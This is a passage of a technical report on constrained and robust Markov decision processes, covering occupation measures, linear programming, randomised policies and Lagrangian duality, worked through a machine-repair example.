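# Constrained and Robust Markov Decision Processes: Limits on Cost and Worst-Case Planning

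## What is a Markov decision process, and what does it leave out?

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of repeated decisions in which each choice affects both the immediate gain and the situation the decision-maker faces next. For example, a shop decides every night how much stock to order, and a doctor decides at each visit whether to change a treatment. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, traces the model to the late 1940s and the 1950s, when operations researchers typically used it to manage inventories. Bellman (1957), in *A Markovian decision process*, analysed a recurrence that came from S. E. Dreyfus's work on another early application, replacing industrial equipment. The same model now underlies reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its decisions by trial and error, and Puterman and Chan (2026), in *Markov Decision Processes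 and Reinforcement Learning*, teach the two subjects together.

In an ordinary MDP, the planner maximises one quantity and assumes that one set of probabilities is correct. Constrained MDPs add limits on other quantities, such as expected damage or expected spending. Robust MDPs allow for errors in the probabilities. Both build on the ordinary theory but lose some of its conveniences, so this section begins with the ordinary theory.

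### The parts of the model

At each time step, the decision maker observes a state s, chooses an action a, receives a reward r(s, a), and moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). The transition kernel P consists of these probability distributions, one for each pair of state and action. The sets of states and actions are finite throughout.

Puterman and Chan (2022), in *Introduction to Markov Decision Processes*, require the state to hold all the relevant information, meaning that the state and the action together determine the transition probabilities and the rewards. The model is called "Markov" because the past affects what happens next only through the present state and action. The decision maker can still use the whole history to choose actions, in which case the sequence of states may not be a Markov chain, even though the underlying model is an MDP.

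The reward is a single real number, so costs go in as negative rewards, and goods of different kinds need a common scale. In Puterman and Chan's example, an action in a fantasy game wins a sword, a shield and a vial of potion. The decision maker puts a number on each item and is then indifferent between any two bundles with the same total. This is harmless enough in a game, but it matters more when one of the items is a broken machine or an injured person.

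To compare streams of rewards, the usual criterion is the discounted return, the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ is at least 0 and below 1. One reading of γ is financial: with γ = 0.95, a unit of reward next period is worth 0.95 now. Puterman and Chan also describe a different reading, in which nothing loses value over time but the process stops after each step with probability 1 − γ, whatever the decision maker does. With γ = 0.9 it then lasts ten steps on average. On either reading the sum stays finite, because rewards no larger than M in size cannot add up to more than M/(1 − γ). The expectation also makes the decision maker risk-neutral, as indifferent between a sure $100 and an even chance of $200 or nothing as between two identical notes.

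A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In general, it may use the whole history of states and actions, and it may choose actions at random. A Markovian policy uses only the current state and the number of steps elapsed, and a stationary policy uses only the current state. A stationary policy that never randomizes is deterministic, and a list with one action per state describes it completely. History-dependent policies can be impractical to store because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with time. The value function of a policy, written v(s), is its discounted return from each starting state s.

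### A machine that can break down

This report uses one small example throughout. A machine is either Working or in Repair. While it works, its operator can run it fast, with a reward of 10 and a breakdown probability of 0.3, or slow, with a reward of 8 and a breakdown probability of 0.1. Repair takes one step, earns no reward, incurs a repair cost of 1, and returns the machine to Working. The discount factor is 0.9.

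| State | Action | Reward | Repair cost | Chance that the next state is Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | fast | 10 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Working | slow | 8 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Repair | wait | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The repair cost stands in its own column and forms no part of the reward.

Suppose the operator always picks the same action in Working, with reward r and breakdown probability p. The value of each state is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever the machine goes next:

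v(Working) = r + 0.9 [(1 − p) v(Working) + p v(Repair)]

v(Repair) = 0.9 v(Working)

Putting the second line into the first leaves (0.1 + 0.09p) v(Working) = r, and so

return from Working = 10r / (1 + 0.9p).

The expected discounted repair cost, c, obeys the same kind of equations with the costs in place of the rewards. Working contributes nothing immediately and Repair contributes 1, so c(Repair) = 1 + 0.9 c(Working), and the solution is

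repair cost from Working = 9p / (1 + 0.9p).

Running fast gives a return of 78.74 and a repair cost of 2.13, while running slow gives 73.39 and 0.83. Running fast earns a reward 25 per cent higher per working step, but the time lost to repairs cancels most of that gain, so its return is only about 7 per cent higher. Its repair cost is more than two and a half times as high.

### The Bellman operator

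With only one choice between two actions, we can try both policies and keep the better one. This quickly becomes impractical with more choices, because twenty states with two actions each already allow more than a million deterministic policies. The standard alternative is to solve a one-step problem repeatedly.

Take any table v that assigns a number to each state. The Bellman operator T turns it into a new table:

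(Tv)(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) ],

where the sum runs over the next states s′. The new number for s is the most that the decision maker could expect by acting once and then quitting, with v(s′) as a parting payment.

T is a contraction, meaning it brings any two tables closer together. Suppose u and v differ by at most d in every state. For a fixed action, the reward is the same in both calculations, so the two scores differ only in their discounted averages of u and v. Both averages use the same weights, so they differ by at most d, and discounting shrinks this to γd. Since each action's score differs by at most γd, the maximum over actions does too. Tu and Tv therefore differ by at most γd in every state.

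It follows that T has exactly one fixed point, a table v* with Tv* = v*, and that applying T repeatedly converges to it from any starting guess. Each application multiplies the error by at most γ. This procedure is called value iteration. For the machine, starting from zero in both states, the first update gives 10 for Working and 0 for Repair, the second gives 16.3 and 9, and the third gives 22.70 and 14.67. The values rise towards 78.74 and 70.87, and 86 updates are enough to guarantee an error below 0.01. Convergence would be slower with a discount factor nearer to 1.

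Grand-Clément presents the result that makes v* worth computing as the "fundamental theorem of MDPs." A policy that chooses, in every state, an action attaining the maximum in Tv* is stationary and deterministic, and its value function is v*. No other policy does better from any starting state, even if it randomizes or uses the full history. Whatever the history, the expected reward from one more step plus the discounted v* at the next state is at most v* at the current state, because the kernel and the rewards do not depend on the history and randomizing over actions only averages their values. When this bound is applied over many steps, the final v* term is multiplied by a high power of γ and goes to zero, so no policy's expected discounted reward can exceed v*.

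We can apply the test to the machine using the values 78.74 and 70.87. In Working, running fast scores 78.74, while running slow for one step and fast thereafter scores 78.16. Running fast is therefore optimal, whether the machine starts in Working or Repair.

A policy can be optimal from one start and still choose badly in states it never reaches from there. Grand-Clément calls a policy uniformly optimal only if it is best from every start. Ordinary MDPs always have such a policy, so most people never need the distinction, but it comes up again later in this report.

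### Counting visits instead of values

Another description of a policy turns out to matter at least as much for constraints. The occupation measure μ(s, a) is the expected discounted number of times that a policy takes action a in state s:

μ(s, a) = Σ γᵗ · Pr(state s and action a at step t), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

Step t contributes γᵗ in total to the entries of μ, so they always add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for the machine. Some authors multiply μ by 1 − γ so that its entries sum to 1. If the machine starts in Working and runs fast, the total of 10 splits into 7.87 discounted visits to Working and 2.13 to Repair. Each visit to Repair costs 1, so the repair cost is also 2.13.

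Reorder the sum that defines the discounted return, collecting the terms by state and action rather than by time, and it becomes

return = Σ μ(s, a) r(s, a), summed over all states and actions.

The return is linear in μ, and so is the discounted total of any other function of state and action, with different weights.

The return is not linear in the policy itself. If the machine's operator tosses a fair coin at every working step to choose between fast and slow, the average reward is 9, the average breakdown probability is 0.2, and the return is 76.27. The midpoint between the two original policies' returns, 78.74 and 73.39, is 76.07. The operator can get exactly this midpoint by tossing the coin once, at the start, and keeping the chosen speed forever. The occupation measure of that policy is the average of the two original policies' occupation measures.

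Tossing a coin once and keeping to the result requires memory, but a stationary policy can achieve the same return without it. The policy chooses a in s with probability μ(s, a) divided by the total of μ over all actions in s. Grand-Clément uses this formula to turn any occupation measure into a stationary policy. Here it gives fast a probability of 0.462 at each working step, slightly under a half because the slow machine spends more time working and so accounts for more of the visits. The return is again 76.07.

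A table of non-negative numbers μ is an occupation measure exactly when, for every state, the discounted visits equal the probability of starting there plus γ times the flow into that state. These balance conditions are linear, so finding the best policy becomes a linear program over μ. The conditions also depend on the transition probabilities P, so the set of possible occupation measures changes when P does. For this reason, Grand-Clément does not use occupation measures when the transitions are uncertain.

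### A limit on repairs, and an error in p

Suppose the operator has a repair budget between 0.83 and 2.13. Running fast exceeds the budget, while running slow stays within it but leaves some of it unused and gives up some reward. Subtracting a penalty for each repair from the reward doesn't solve this, because the result is another ordinary MDP, which has an optimal policy that is deterministic. The only two deterministic policies are fast and slow, so the operator ends up running slow if the penalty is high and fast if it is low.

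Skalse and Abate prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2023) that the difficulty is general. They consider tasks of the form "maximise one reward while another stays above a threshold", which include capping a cost, since a cost is a reward with its sign flipped. Outside trivial cases, no single reward function can rank all policies in the same order as such a task does, because the task would have to amount to a fixed weighting of the two rewards, and a threshold does not. The trivial cases are those where no policy exceeds the threshold, every policy meets it, or the two rewards already rank policies identically.

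Requiring a reward to reproduce the whole ranking of policies is a strict test, and Skalse and Abate acknowledge a weaker one, which requires only that the desired policy be optimal. For any stationary deterministic policy, some reward passes this weaker test. But the best policy under a constraint may have to choose actions at random, and whenever a randomised policy is optimal for an ordinary reward, some deterministic policy is optimal too. That reward therefore ranks the acceptable policy equal to one that exceeds the limit or leaves part of it unused.

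The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) illustrates this with a two-state example, whose signs are changed here to match a cap on cost. Only the first step counts (γ = 0). In the left state, the agent can stay, with no reward or cost, or move right, for a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. In the right state, its only action has a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. The expected cost must not exceed zero. If the process starts on the left with probability 0.75, the agent can move right from there at most a third of the time, and the best return is 0.5. Without randomising, it would always have to stay, and the return would be 0.25. If the process starts on the left with probability 0.5 or less, the agent can always move right. The best policy may therefore have to randomise, and it depends on where the process is likely to start. An ordinary MDP never requires either.

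The model also leaves out uncertainty about the transition probabilities in the kernel, which have to be estimated, usually from limited data. An engineer who saw six breakdowns in twenty fast steps would estimate p at 0.3, with a standard error of about 0.10. The usual approach is to treat that estimate as the nominal model and compute an optimal policy for it. Grand-Clément warns that this policy may not perform well under other transition probabilities, even nearby ones, because values depend on the kernel in a complicated way.

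In the machine example, running fast stops being the better policy once the true breakdown probability passes 0.403, about one standard error above the estimate of 0.3. At 0.45, running fast returns 71.17, less than the 73.39 from running slow, and its repair cost is 2.88 instead of the 2.13 predicted by the nominal model. The policy would then exceed a budget of 2.5, even though it meets that budget under the nominal model. The Bellman operator doesn't account for this risk because it uses a single transition kernel, with no uncertainty set of alternatives around it. Its answer for p = 0.3 is the same whether the estimate rests on twenty observations or twenty thousand.

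## How does a constrained MDP limit what a policy may do?

A constrained MDP (CMDP) keeps a cost such as machine repairs out of the reward and sets a limit on it instead. It has the states, actions, transition kernel and reward r(s, a) of an ordinary MDP, and adds K cost functions c₁(s, a), …, c_K(s, a) with limits d₁, …, d_K. It also fixes a starting distribution β, where β(s) is the probability that the process starts in state s. The planner's problem is to

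maximise E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

subject to E[ Σ γᵗ cₖ(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ dₖ for k = 1, …, K,

with the sums running over t = 0, 1, 2, … The choice is over all policies, including those that use the whole history or choose at random. A policy is feasible if it meets every limit. In an ordinary MDP every policy is feasible, so the question never comes up. In a CMDP there may be no feasible policy at all, and *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* treats finding out as a problem in its own right. The limits apply to expected totals, so a single run can cost much more than dₖ without breaking anything.

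Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* sets out the same problem with different conventions. *Robustness of policies in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Zadorojniy and Shwartz, 2005) restates several of the book's theorems for a planner who minimises a cost and multiplies every discounted sum by 1 − γ. With this scaling, a limit of 1.5 on the machine's repair cost becomes 0.15, which is perhaps easier to read because it means that Repair may take up at most 15 per cent of the machine's discounted time.

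### Queues, networks and linear programs

Much of the interest in CMDPs came from communication networks. Altman's *Applications of Markov Decision Processes in Communication Networks* describes how separate networks for telephony, data and cable television gave way to single networks carrying all three kinds of traffic, which have different requirements for delay, loss and throughput. Zadorojniy's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Application to Wireless Communications* (2004) says that a delay beyond about 0.1 second quickly becomes intolerable on a voice call, while the sender of a file mostly cares about throughput.

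Battery-powered transmitters face a similar conflict. Sending at high power gets more packets through at the first attempt and shortens the delay, but it drains the battery. To combine the two in one reward, an engineer would have to decide how much energy a millisecond of delay is worth. Setting a limit on one of them avoids that decision. Zadorojniy minimises delay under a limit on average power, while Singh, Gupta and Shroff (2020), in *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints*, minimise power under a limit on the average queue. Both versions are CMDPs, and the choice depends on which quantity the engineer can set a firm limit for.

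Linear programming, the main computational tool, is older than these applications. Kallenberg (2012), in *Derman's book as inspiration*, dates its use for MDPs to 1960, when D'Epenoux introduced it for discounted problems and De Ghellinck and Manne did the same for long-run averages. He regards a chapter on state-action frequencies and problems with constraints in Cyrus Derman's 1970 book as the starting point for the study of constrained MDPs. Derman and Veinott (1972), in *Constrained Markov Decision Chains*, then gave an algorithm for average costs that covers processes that can settle into separate groups of states, a case earlier solutions had excluded.

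### Deriving the linear program

A policy's return and costs depend only on its occupation measure μ, and they are all linear in μ. The planner can therefore choose μ directly instead of searching over every history-dependent policy, as long as it can tell which tables of numbers are occupation measures.

Take any state s′ and count the discounted visits to it. At step 0 the process is there with probability β(s′). At a later step, it must have arrived from some state s in which the policy took some action a, so

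Pr(sₜ₊₁ = s′) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a),

summed over all s and a. This holds even if the policy remembers everything, because the next state depends only on the current state and action. Multiplying both sides by γᵗ⁺¹, adding over t and putting back the visit at step 0 gives the flow-balance equation for s′. The full problem is then to choose the numbers μ(s, a) to

maximise Σ μ(s, a) r(s, a)

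subject to

- Σₐ μ(s′, a) = β(s′) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) μ(s, a) for every state s′ (flow balance)
- Σ μ(s, a) cₖ(s, a) ≤ dₖ for every k (cost limits)
- μ(s, a) ≥ 0 for every s and a (non-negativity).

This is a linear program with one variable for each state-action pair and one row for each state and each cost limit. Standard software solves it in time that grows polynomially with the size of the model.

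The solution is a table of visits, which the operator needs to turn into a rule for acting. As in the previous section, normalising the table gives the policy π(a | s), which is μ(s, a) divided by the sum of μ over all actions in state s. If that sum is zero, the policy never reaches s, so its action there can be anything.

We still have to check that this policy produces the visits in the table. If m(s) is the table's total for state s, substituting π into the balance equations leaves one equation per state, m(s′) = β(s′) + γ Σ m(s) π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a). The policy's visit counts satisfy the same equations. Because γ is below 1, the equations have only one solution (the contraction argument for the Bellman operator also works here, with absolute differences added up over the states), so the policy's counts must match the table's. Every table that passes the linear tests is therefore the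 occupation measure of a stationary policy.

It follows that stationary policies can achieve the same expected totals as history-dependent ones. Normalising the μ of any history-dependent policy gives a policy that depends only on the current state but has the same expected return and the same expected value of every cost. This is why Altman, and later Zadorojniy and Shwartz, can restrict the search to stationary policies without losing anything.

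### The shape of the achievable set

The balance equations and non-negativity conditions are linear, and the entries of μ add up to 1/(1 − γ), so the achievable occupation measures form a polytope, a bounded shape with flat faces and finitely many corners. Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum describe the corners as the occupation measures of the deterministic stationary policies in *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs*.

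If a policy randomises between two actions in a state it visits, its occupation measure is a weighted average of the measures of two policies that each always take one of those actions there. It therefore lies between two other points and cannot be a corner. To see why a deterministic policy's occupation measure is a corner, suppose it were the average of two different occupation measures. It has a zero for every action the policy doesn't take, and no entry can be negative, so the other two must have zeros in the same places. They then describe policies that act identically in every state they reach, so the two measures must be identical.

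A linear objective on a polytope always reaches its maximum at some corner, which is another way to see why ordinary MDPs have deterministic optimal policies. A cost limit makes a flat cut through the polytope and may remove the best corner. The cut also creates new corners partway along the old edges, and the policies at those corners randomise. The remaining set is still closed and bounded, so if any feasible policy exists, an optimal one does too.

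### The machine with a repair limit of 1.5

Suppose that the machine starts in Working and its expected discounted repair cost must not exceed 1.5. Write x for the discounted number of fast steps, z for slow steps and y for steps in Repair, which is also the repair cost. The linear program is to maximise 10x + 8z subject to

x + z = 1 + 0.9 (0.7x + 0.9z + y)

y = 0.9 (0.3x + 0.1z)

y ≤ 1.5

with x, z and y non-negative. There are three unknowns and two balance equations, so the polytope is just a line segment. At one end is the fast policy, with 7.87 fast steps and 2.13 in Repair. At the other is the slow policy, with 9.17 slow steps and 0.83 in Repair. The return rises steadily towards the fast end, so the operator should move as far that way as the limit allows and stop where y = 1.5.

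The discounted steps always total 10, which leaves 8.5 for working. The second equation becomes 0.27x + 0.09z = 1.5, and the solution is x = 4.083 and z = 4.417. The optimal policy therefore runs fast with probability 4.083/8.5 = 0.480 at each working step and slow otherwise. It earns 40.83 from the fast steps and 35.33 from the slow ones, or 76.17 in total.

No deterministic stationary policy matches this. Running fast breaks the limit, and running slow earns 2.77 less.

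Other limits change the answer in a regular way.

| Limit on repair cost | Probability of fast | Discounted working steps | Best return |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.83 | no feasible policy | – | – |
| 1.0 | 0.117 | 9.0 | 74.11 |
| 1.5 | 0.480 | 8.5 | 76.17 |
| 2.0 | 0.889 | 8.0 | 78.22 |
| 2.13 or more | 1 | 7.87 | 78.74 |

When the limit on repair cost is between 0.83 and 2.13, the best return rises by 4.11 for each unit added to the limit. This rate is the limit's Lagrange multiplier.

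### How much randomising does a policy need?

The machine's policy randomises in one state between two actions. Larger problems might seem to need coin tosses everywhere, but they don't. A theorem in Altman's book, which Zadorojniy and Shwartz restate, guarantees an optimal policy for which

Σ over states of (number of actions used − 1) ≤ K.

With one cost limit, this policy picks a fixed action in every state except at most one, where it may randomise between two actions. With two limits, it may randomise between two actions in each of two states, or among three actions in a single state. These bounds hold for any number of states.

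The bound holds because some optimal solution to a linear program has no more positive variables than rows. This program has |S| + K rows, where |S| is the number of states and K is the number of limits. If the policy visits every state, each state needs at least one action with a positive entry, which leaves at most K positive entries for extra actions. States that the policy never visits don't change this count, because their rows contain only zeros. Each limit with room left over lowers the maximum number of extra actions by one, because the unused amount is itself a positive variable. If a policy meets two limits exactly and stays strictly below three others, it needs at most two extra actions.

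In many applications, randomized policies are undesirable, and an engineer might prefer the best deterministic policy even if its return is lower. But solving a CMDP over deterministic policies is NP-hard even with a single limit, and with two limits it can be NP-hard just to find a feasible policy. The linear program is easy because its solution can be any point in the polytope. Allowing only deterministic policies restricts the search to the original corners, and their number grows exponentially with the number of states.

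Zadorojniy and Shwartz also studied how changing the limits affects the optimal policy. A small change can require a very different policy. However, they prove that if an optimal policy randomises, changing only the probabilities of the actions it already uses gives a policy that is optimal when the limits equal its new costs. If there is one limit and the policy meets it exactly, an engineer can therefore keep the policy optimal over some range of limits by adjusting a single probability. For the machine, this works for limits from 0.83 to 2.13.

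### Tossing the coin once or at every step

The operator could also choose a speed at random once, before the machine starts, and keep it forever. To spend 1.5 on average, the operator must then choose fast with probability 0.519, compared with 0.480 under the stationary policy.

As with the fair coin in the previous section, the two numbers differ because a fast machine spends less time working. To get the weight on an action at the start, Denardo and colleagues divide its discounted uses under the stationary policy by the visits the state would get if the policy always took that action there. The weight is 4.083/7.874 = 0.519 for fast and 4.417/9.174 = 0.481 for slow. Both ways of randomising have the same occupation measure, so they earn the same 76.17 and have the same expected total for any other function of state and action.

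Their runs differ, though. Under the initial draw, each machine keeps one speed forever. A little over half run fast, with an expected repair cost of 2.13, and the rest run slow, with an expected cost of 0.83. The average over machines meets the limit, but once a machine is drawn as fast, its expected cost is above the limit. With a toss at each working step, every machine starts with the same expected cost of 1.5. This difference probably matters to the owner of a single machine, but it may not matter to an operator with a thousand machines and a shared repair budget.

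Denardo and colleagues show that K limits require a random choice among at most K + 1 deterministic stationary policies, which can be ordered so that each differs from the next in only one state. This strengthens a result from Feinberg and Shwartz's *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (1996), which established the bound on extra actions for countably many states.

Feinberg and Shwartz also found optimal policies that vary with the time step and need almost no randomising. For the machine, one such policy runs fast during the first six steps whenever the machine is working. At the seventh step, it runs fast with probability 0.727 if the machine is working, and from then on it always runs slow. Its repair cost is 1.5 and its return is again 76.17, because any two policies on the line segment with the same repair cost have the same return. Removing the random choice and running slow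 from the seventh step would lower the cost to 1.45 and the return to 75.96. A deterministic policy can therefore come close to the optimum if its actions may depend on the time step.

### Why the starting distribution matters

An ordinary MDP has a policy that is best from every starting state, but a constrained MDP generally does not, because its cost limit applies to an average over the starting states and everything that happens later. Zadorojniy points out that a policy optimal from one state may not even be feasible from another, and that some states may have no feasible policy.

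The machine shows both problems. If it starts in Repair, it pays 1 immediately, and the policy with probability 0.480 then has an expected cost of 1 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 2.35. Even running slow would cost 1.74, so no policy can meet a limit of 1.5 from there. Now suppose that it starts in Repair with probability b and otherwise in Working. The balance equations give

probability of fast = (0.735 − b) / 1.53

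best return = 76.17 − 11.11b

as long as b is at most 0.735. At b = 0.2, the right probability is 0.350 instead of 0.480, and an operator who kept the old policy would spend 1.67. At b = 0.5 it is 0.154. Above 0.735, the problem has no feasible policy.

In the feasible cases, machines that start in Working stay below the cost limit, which offsets the excess from those that start in Repair. Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, express this more generally by stating that the optimal return V*(β) is concave in β. A planner facing a mixture of starting states could solve the CMDP separately for each one, remember where the process began, and use the matching policy. This earns the weighted average of the separate optimal returns. Applying the limit to the average cost across starting states can do no worse, since the planner may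 then allow more cost where it yields the most reward. Remembering the starting state also keeps the policy within the limits for any β, if each state has a feasible policy, but it requires a separate solution for every state.

Solving a CMDP again whenever the starting distribution β changes can be slow, so Tercan and Ozay used the old solution to bound the new optimal return. Their best bound reuses the old solution's dual variables (Lagrange multipliers and state values). These may no longer be optimal, but they still give a valid upper bound on the return of any feasible policy from the new starting distribution. They tested the bound on 100 random CMDPs, each with 100 states, three actions and two constraints. They first solved each CMDP for a uniform starting distribution, then tried 150 other distributions at various distances from it. For the distributions furthest from uniform, the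 median gap between the bound and the true optimum was about 0.3 per cent, compared with 9 per cent for a bound from general perturbation theory and 61 per cent for one based on concavity.

A policy computed for one starting distribution may do poorly from another, even when the optimal return from the new start is tightly bounded. In Tercan and Ozay's second test, a motor must hold a pendulum upright above water, with limits on its time under water and on the energy used. They computed optimal policies for three starting distributions and tried each policy on 100 random ones. The policy for a start near the top stayed feasible and within 0.01 of the best return in 33 per cent of the trials. The policy for a uniform start did so in 51 per cent, and the policy for a start near the bottom in only 1 per cent.

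The top-start policy usually failed by breaking the energy limit. From an upright start, the pendulum rarely gets into positions that need a strong push, so a policy can use energy freely in those positions and add little to its expected cost. When the pendulum often starts in them, the same behavior adds much more. The other two policies were feasible from a wider range of starts, but they used energy cautiously and gave up some return. The planner in a CMDP therefore also has to get the start distribution β right. Checking an existing policy takes little computation, because its expected cost under any β is the weighted average of its costs from the separate states.

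### Long-run averages and infinite state spaces

Network engineers often care about long-run average delay or power, undiscounted. The linear program stays almost the same, except that the entries of μ become long-run fractions of time that add up to 1, and γ and the starting term β(s′) drop out of the balance equations. If Repair may take at most 15 per cent of the machine's time in the long run, the optimal policy runs fast with probability 0.382 and earns an average of 7.45 per step.

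This simple version requires the MDP to be unichain, which means that under every stationary policy the process ends up in a single group of states that it keeps revisiting. The average reward and costs are then the same from every starting state, as Singh and colleagues note, so the dependence on β disappears. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that the corners of the polytope are again exactly the occupation measures of deterministic policies. The machine is clearly unichain, but a large model may be hard to check because the general problem is NP-complete, a result Kallenberg credits to Tsitsiklis.

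Without this condition, stationary policies may no longer be enough. Suppose a process starts in state A, where staying earns 1 and costs 1 at each step. It can also move to state B, where it earns nothing, costs nothing and remains forever. The average cost must not exceed 0.5. A stationary policy that never leaves A exceeds the limit, and one that leaves with any positive probability eventually ends up in B and has an average reward of zero. A better policy leaves A with probability 0.5 at the first step and otherwise stays there forever. Its average reward and cost are both 0.5. This policy depends only on the current state and the time, and Kallenberg reports that such Markovian policies are always sufficient in finite models.

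The example also shows how planning under a limit can conflict with planning one step at a time. Once the coin has kept the process in A, the policy has an average cost of 1 from then on. A planner who reconsidered the problem at that point would find the limit broken and want to toss again. Under Bellman's principle of optimality, the rest of an optimal plan should remain optimal from whatever state the process has reached. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) proves that even a unique optimal policy can violate this principle in this way. Limits that apply to each run, instead of to the average over runs, avoid the conflict.

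When there are infinitely many states, the linear formula for average cost, which multiplies each state's cost by the long-run fraction of time spent there and adds the results, can fail. Altman and Shwartz (1991), in *Markov Decision Problems and State-Action Frequencies*, consider a process that moves from state 1 to 2 to 3 and so on, with a cost of 1 at every step. Its average cost is 1, but the formula gives 0 because the long-run fraction of time in any particular state is zero. To rule this out, they require the process to return repeatedly to one group of states, and its time not to shift towards ever more distant ones. For a queue, this roughly means that the line must not grow without end.

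Discounted problems are easier because the distant future carries little weight. *Denumerable Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Finite Approximations* shows that stationary policies remain optimal with countably many states, although the linear program has infinitely many variables, so a computer can only approximate it. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) uses the matching result for a very general class of spaces that includes continuous ones: for any policy there is a stationary randomised policy with the same occupation measure. In *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with an absorbing state*, Piunovskiy and Zhang (2024) prove that the bound on mixing also holds under mild conditions: a mixture of at most K + 1 deterministic stationary policies is optimal, even for undiscounted total costs, if the costs are non-negative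 and the process can come to a stop.

In some continuous models, a policy does not need to randomise. *On the Feinberg-Piunovskiy Theorem and its extension to chattering policies* (2025) covers atomless models, in which no single state has a positive probability, and shows that deterministic stationary policies are sufficient even under constraints. The policy can use variation in the state instead of a coin flip. If a machine's temperature varied continuously and had no effect on breakdowns, the operator could run the machine fast below a threshold temperature and slow above it, choosing the threshold so that it runs fast for the required share of the time.

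## How do Lagrange multipliers solve a constrained MDP?

When the machine's repair limit rises by one unit, its best return rises by 4.11, so the operator should pay at most 4.11 for permission to spend that extra unit. The method of Lagrange multipliers replaces the limit with such a price. It subtracts the price from the return for every unit of cost and finds the lowest price at which the operator gains nothing by overspending. For any given price, the problem is an ordinary MDP, which value iteration can solve.

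### From a limit to a price

Write R(π) for the discounted return of a policy π and Cₖ(π) for its discounted cost of kind k. The Lagrangian is

L(π, λ) = R(π) − Σ λₖ (Cₖ(π) − dₖ),

with one multiplier λₖ ≥ 0 for each limit dₖ. Overspending by one unit lowers the score by λₖ, and underspending by one unit raises it by the same amount. Once the multipliers are fixed, the terms λₖdₖ are constants, and the rest of L is the discounted sum of

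r(s, a) − Σ λₖ cₖ(s, a).

Maximising L over policies therefore means solving an ordinary MDP with this reward. The maximum value for each λ defines the dual function, g(λ) = max over π of L(π, λ).

For any nonnegative multipliers λ, g(λ) is at least as high as the best return in the constrained problem. A feasible policy keeps each cost within its limit, so the multiplier terms never lower its score. Each choice of λ gives an upper bound, and the dual problem is to find the lowest one. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) point out in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that this problem is convex, because g is a maximum of functions linear in λ, and that it has only as many unknowns as there are limits.

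For the machine with a repair limit of 1.5, we only need to compare the two deterministic policies.

| Price per unit of repair cost | Score of fast | Score of slow | Upper bound g(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.74 | 73.39 | 78.74 |
| 2 | 77.49 | 74.74 | 77.49 |
| 37/9 (about 4.11) | 76.17 | 76.17 | 76.17 |
| 6 | 74.98 | 77.44 | 77.44 |

The bound is lowest when the multiplier is 37/9. With that multiplier, running fast earns (100 − 11.1)/1.27 = 70 after the repair penalty, and running slow earns (80 − 3.7)/1.09 = 70. Adding back the constant 1.5 × 37/9 gives 76.17, which is also the optimum of the linear program in the previous section.

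### Why the bound is exact

The two numbers agree, a property called strong duality, because returns and costs are linear in the occupation measure. Let P(d) be the best return when the limits are d. If we average the occupation measures of the best policies for two sets of limits, the result is also an occupation measure, and its return and costs are the averages of the originals. The best return at the averaged limits is therefore at least the average of the two best returns, so P is concave.

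A concave function lies on or below any line that touches it from above (or plane, with several limits). Let λ* be the slope of such a line at the actual limits d. It can't be negative, because looser limits never lower the best return. Now take any policy π, feasible or not. It would be feasible if the limits were equal to its own costs, so

R(π) ≤ P(C(π)) ≤ P(d) + Σ λ*ₖ (Cₖ(π) − dₖ).

Moving the sum to the left gives L(π, λ*) ≤ P(d) for every policy π, so g(λ*) ≤ P(d). Since g(λ*) is also an upper bound on P(d), the two are equal.

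Paternain and colleagues prove the result for continuous states and actions in essentially this way. This isn't obvious, because the return is not a concave function of the policy itself. Altman (1998), in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, shows that under suitable conditions there is also no duality gap for countably many states.

The proof relies on averaging policies. If the operator could only use deterministic stationary policies, the best return under a limit of 1.5 would be 73.39, while the dual bound would still be 76.17. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) shows that this duality gap vanishes in atomless models, where variation in the state can replace explicit randomization. The proof also needs a single known transition kernel. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained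 Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example with a duality gap that disappears when the model uncertainty is removed.

Most versions of the theorem assume the Slater condition, which requires some policy to meet every limit with room to spare. Without it, d may lie at the very edge of the limits that any policy can meet, and there the touching line could be vertical, with no finite price. This can't happen in a finite CMDP, where P is made of flat pieces and linear programming duality needs only a feasible policy. But the Slater condition is still useful there because it bounds the prices. If a policy π₀ leaves at least ζ unspent under every limit, then putting it into L(π, λ*) ≤ P(d) gives

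Σ λ*ₖ ≤ (P(d) − R(π₀)) / ζ.

Running the machine slow keeps the cost 0.674 below the limit and gives 2.77 less reward than the optimum, so the optimal multiplier is at most 2.77/0.674 = 4.11, and here it equals that bound. If the limit equalled the cost of running slow, every multiplier of 4.11 or more would be optimal.

### The right price does not choose the policy

It is tempting to conclude that the operator only needs to know the price of 37/9. But at that price, Working is worth 70 and Repair 58.89, and one more step of running fast scores

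10 + 0.9 (0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 58.89) = 70.

Running slow for one more step also scores 70. The operator is therefore indifferent at every working step, and every policy scores 70, including policies that depend on the whole history. A standard solver would return one of the two deterministic policies, but neither solves the constrained problem. Changing the multiplier slightly doesn't help, because it only makes one of them strictly better than the other.

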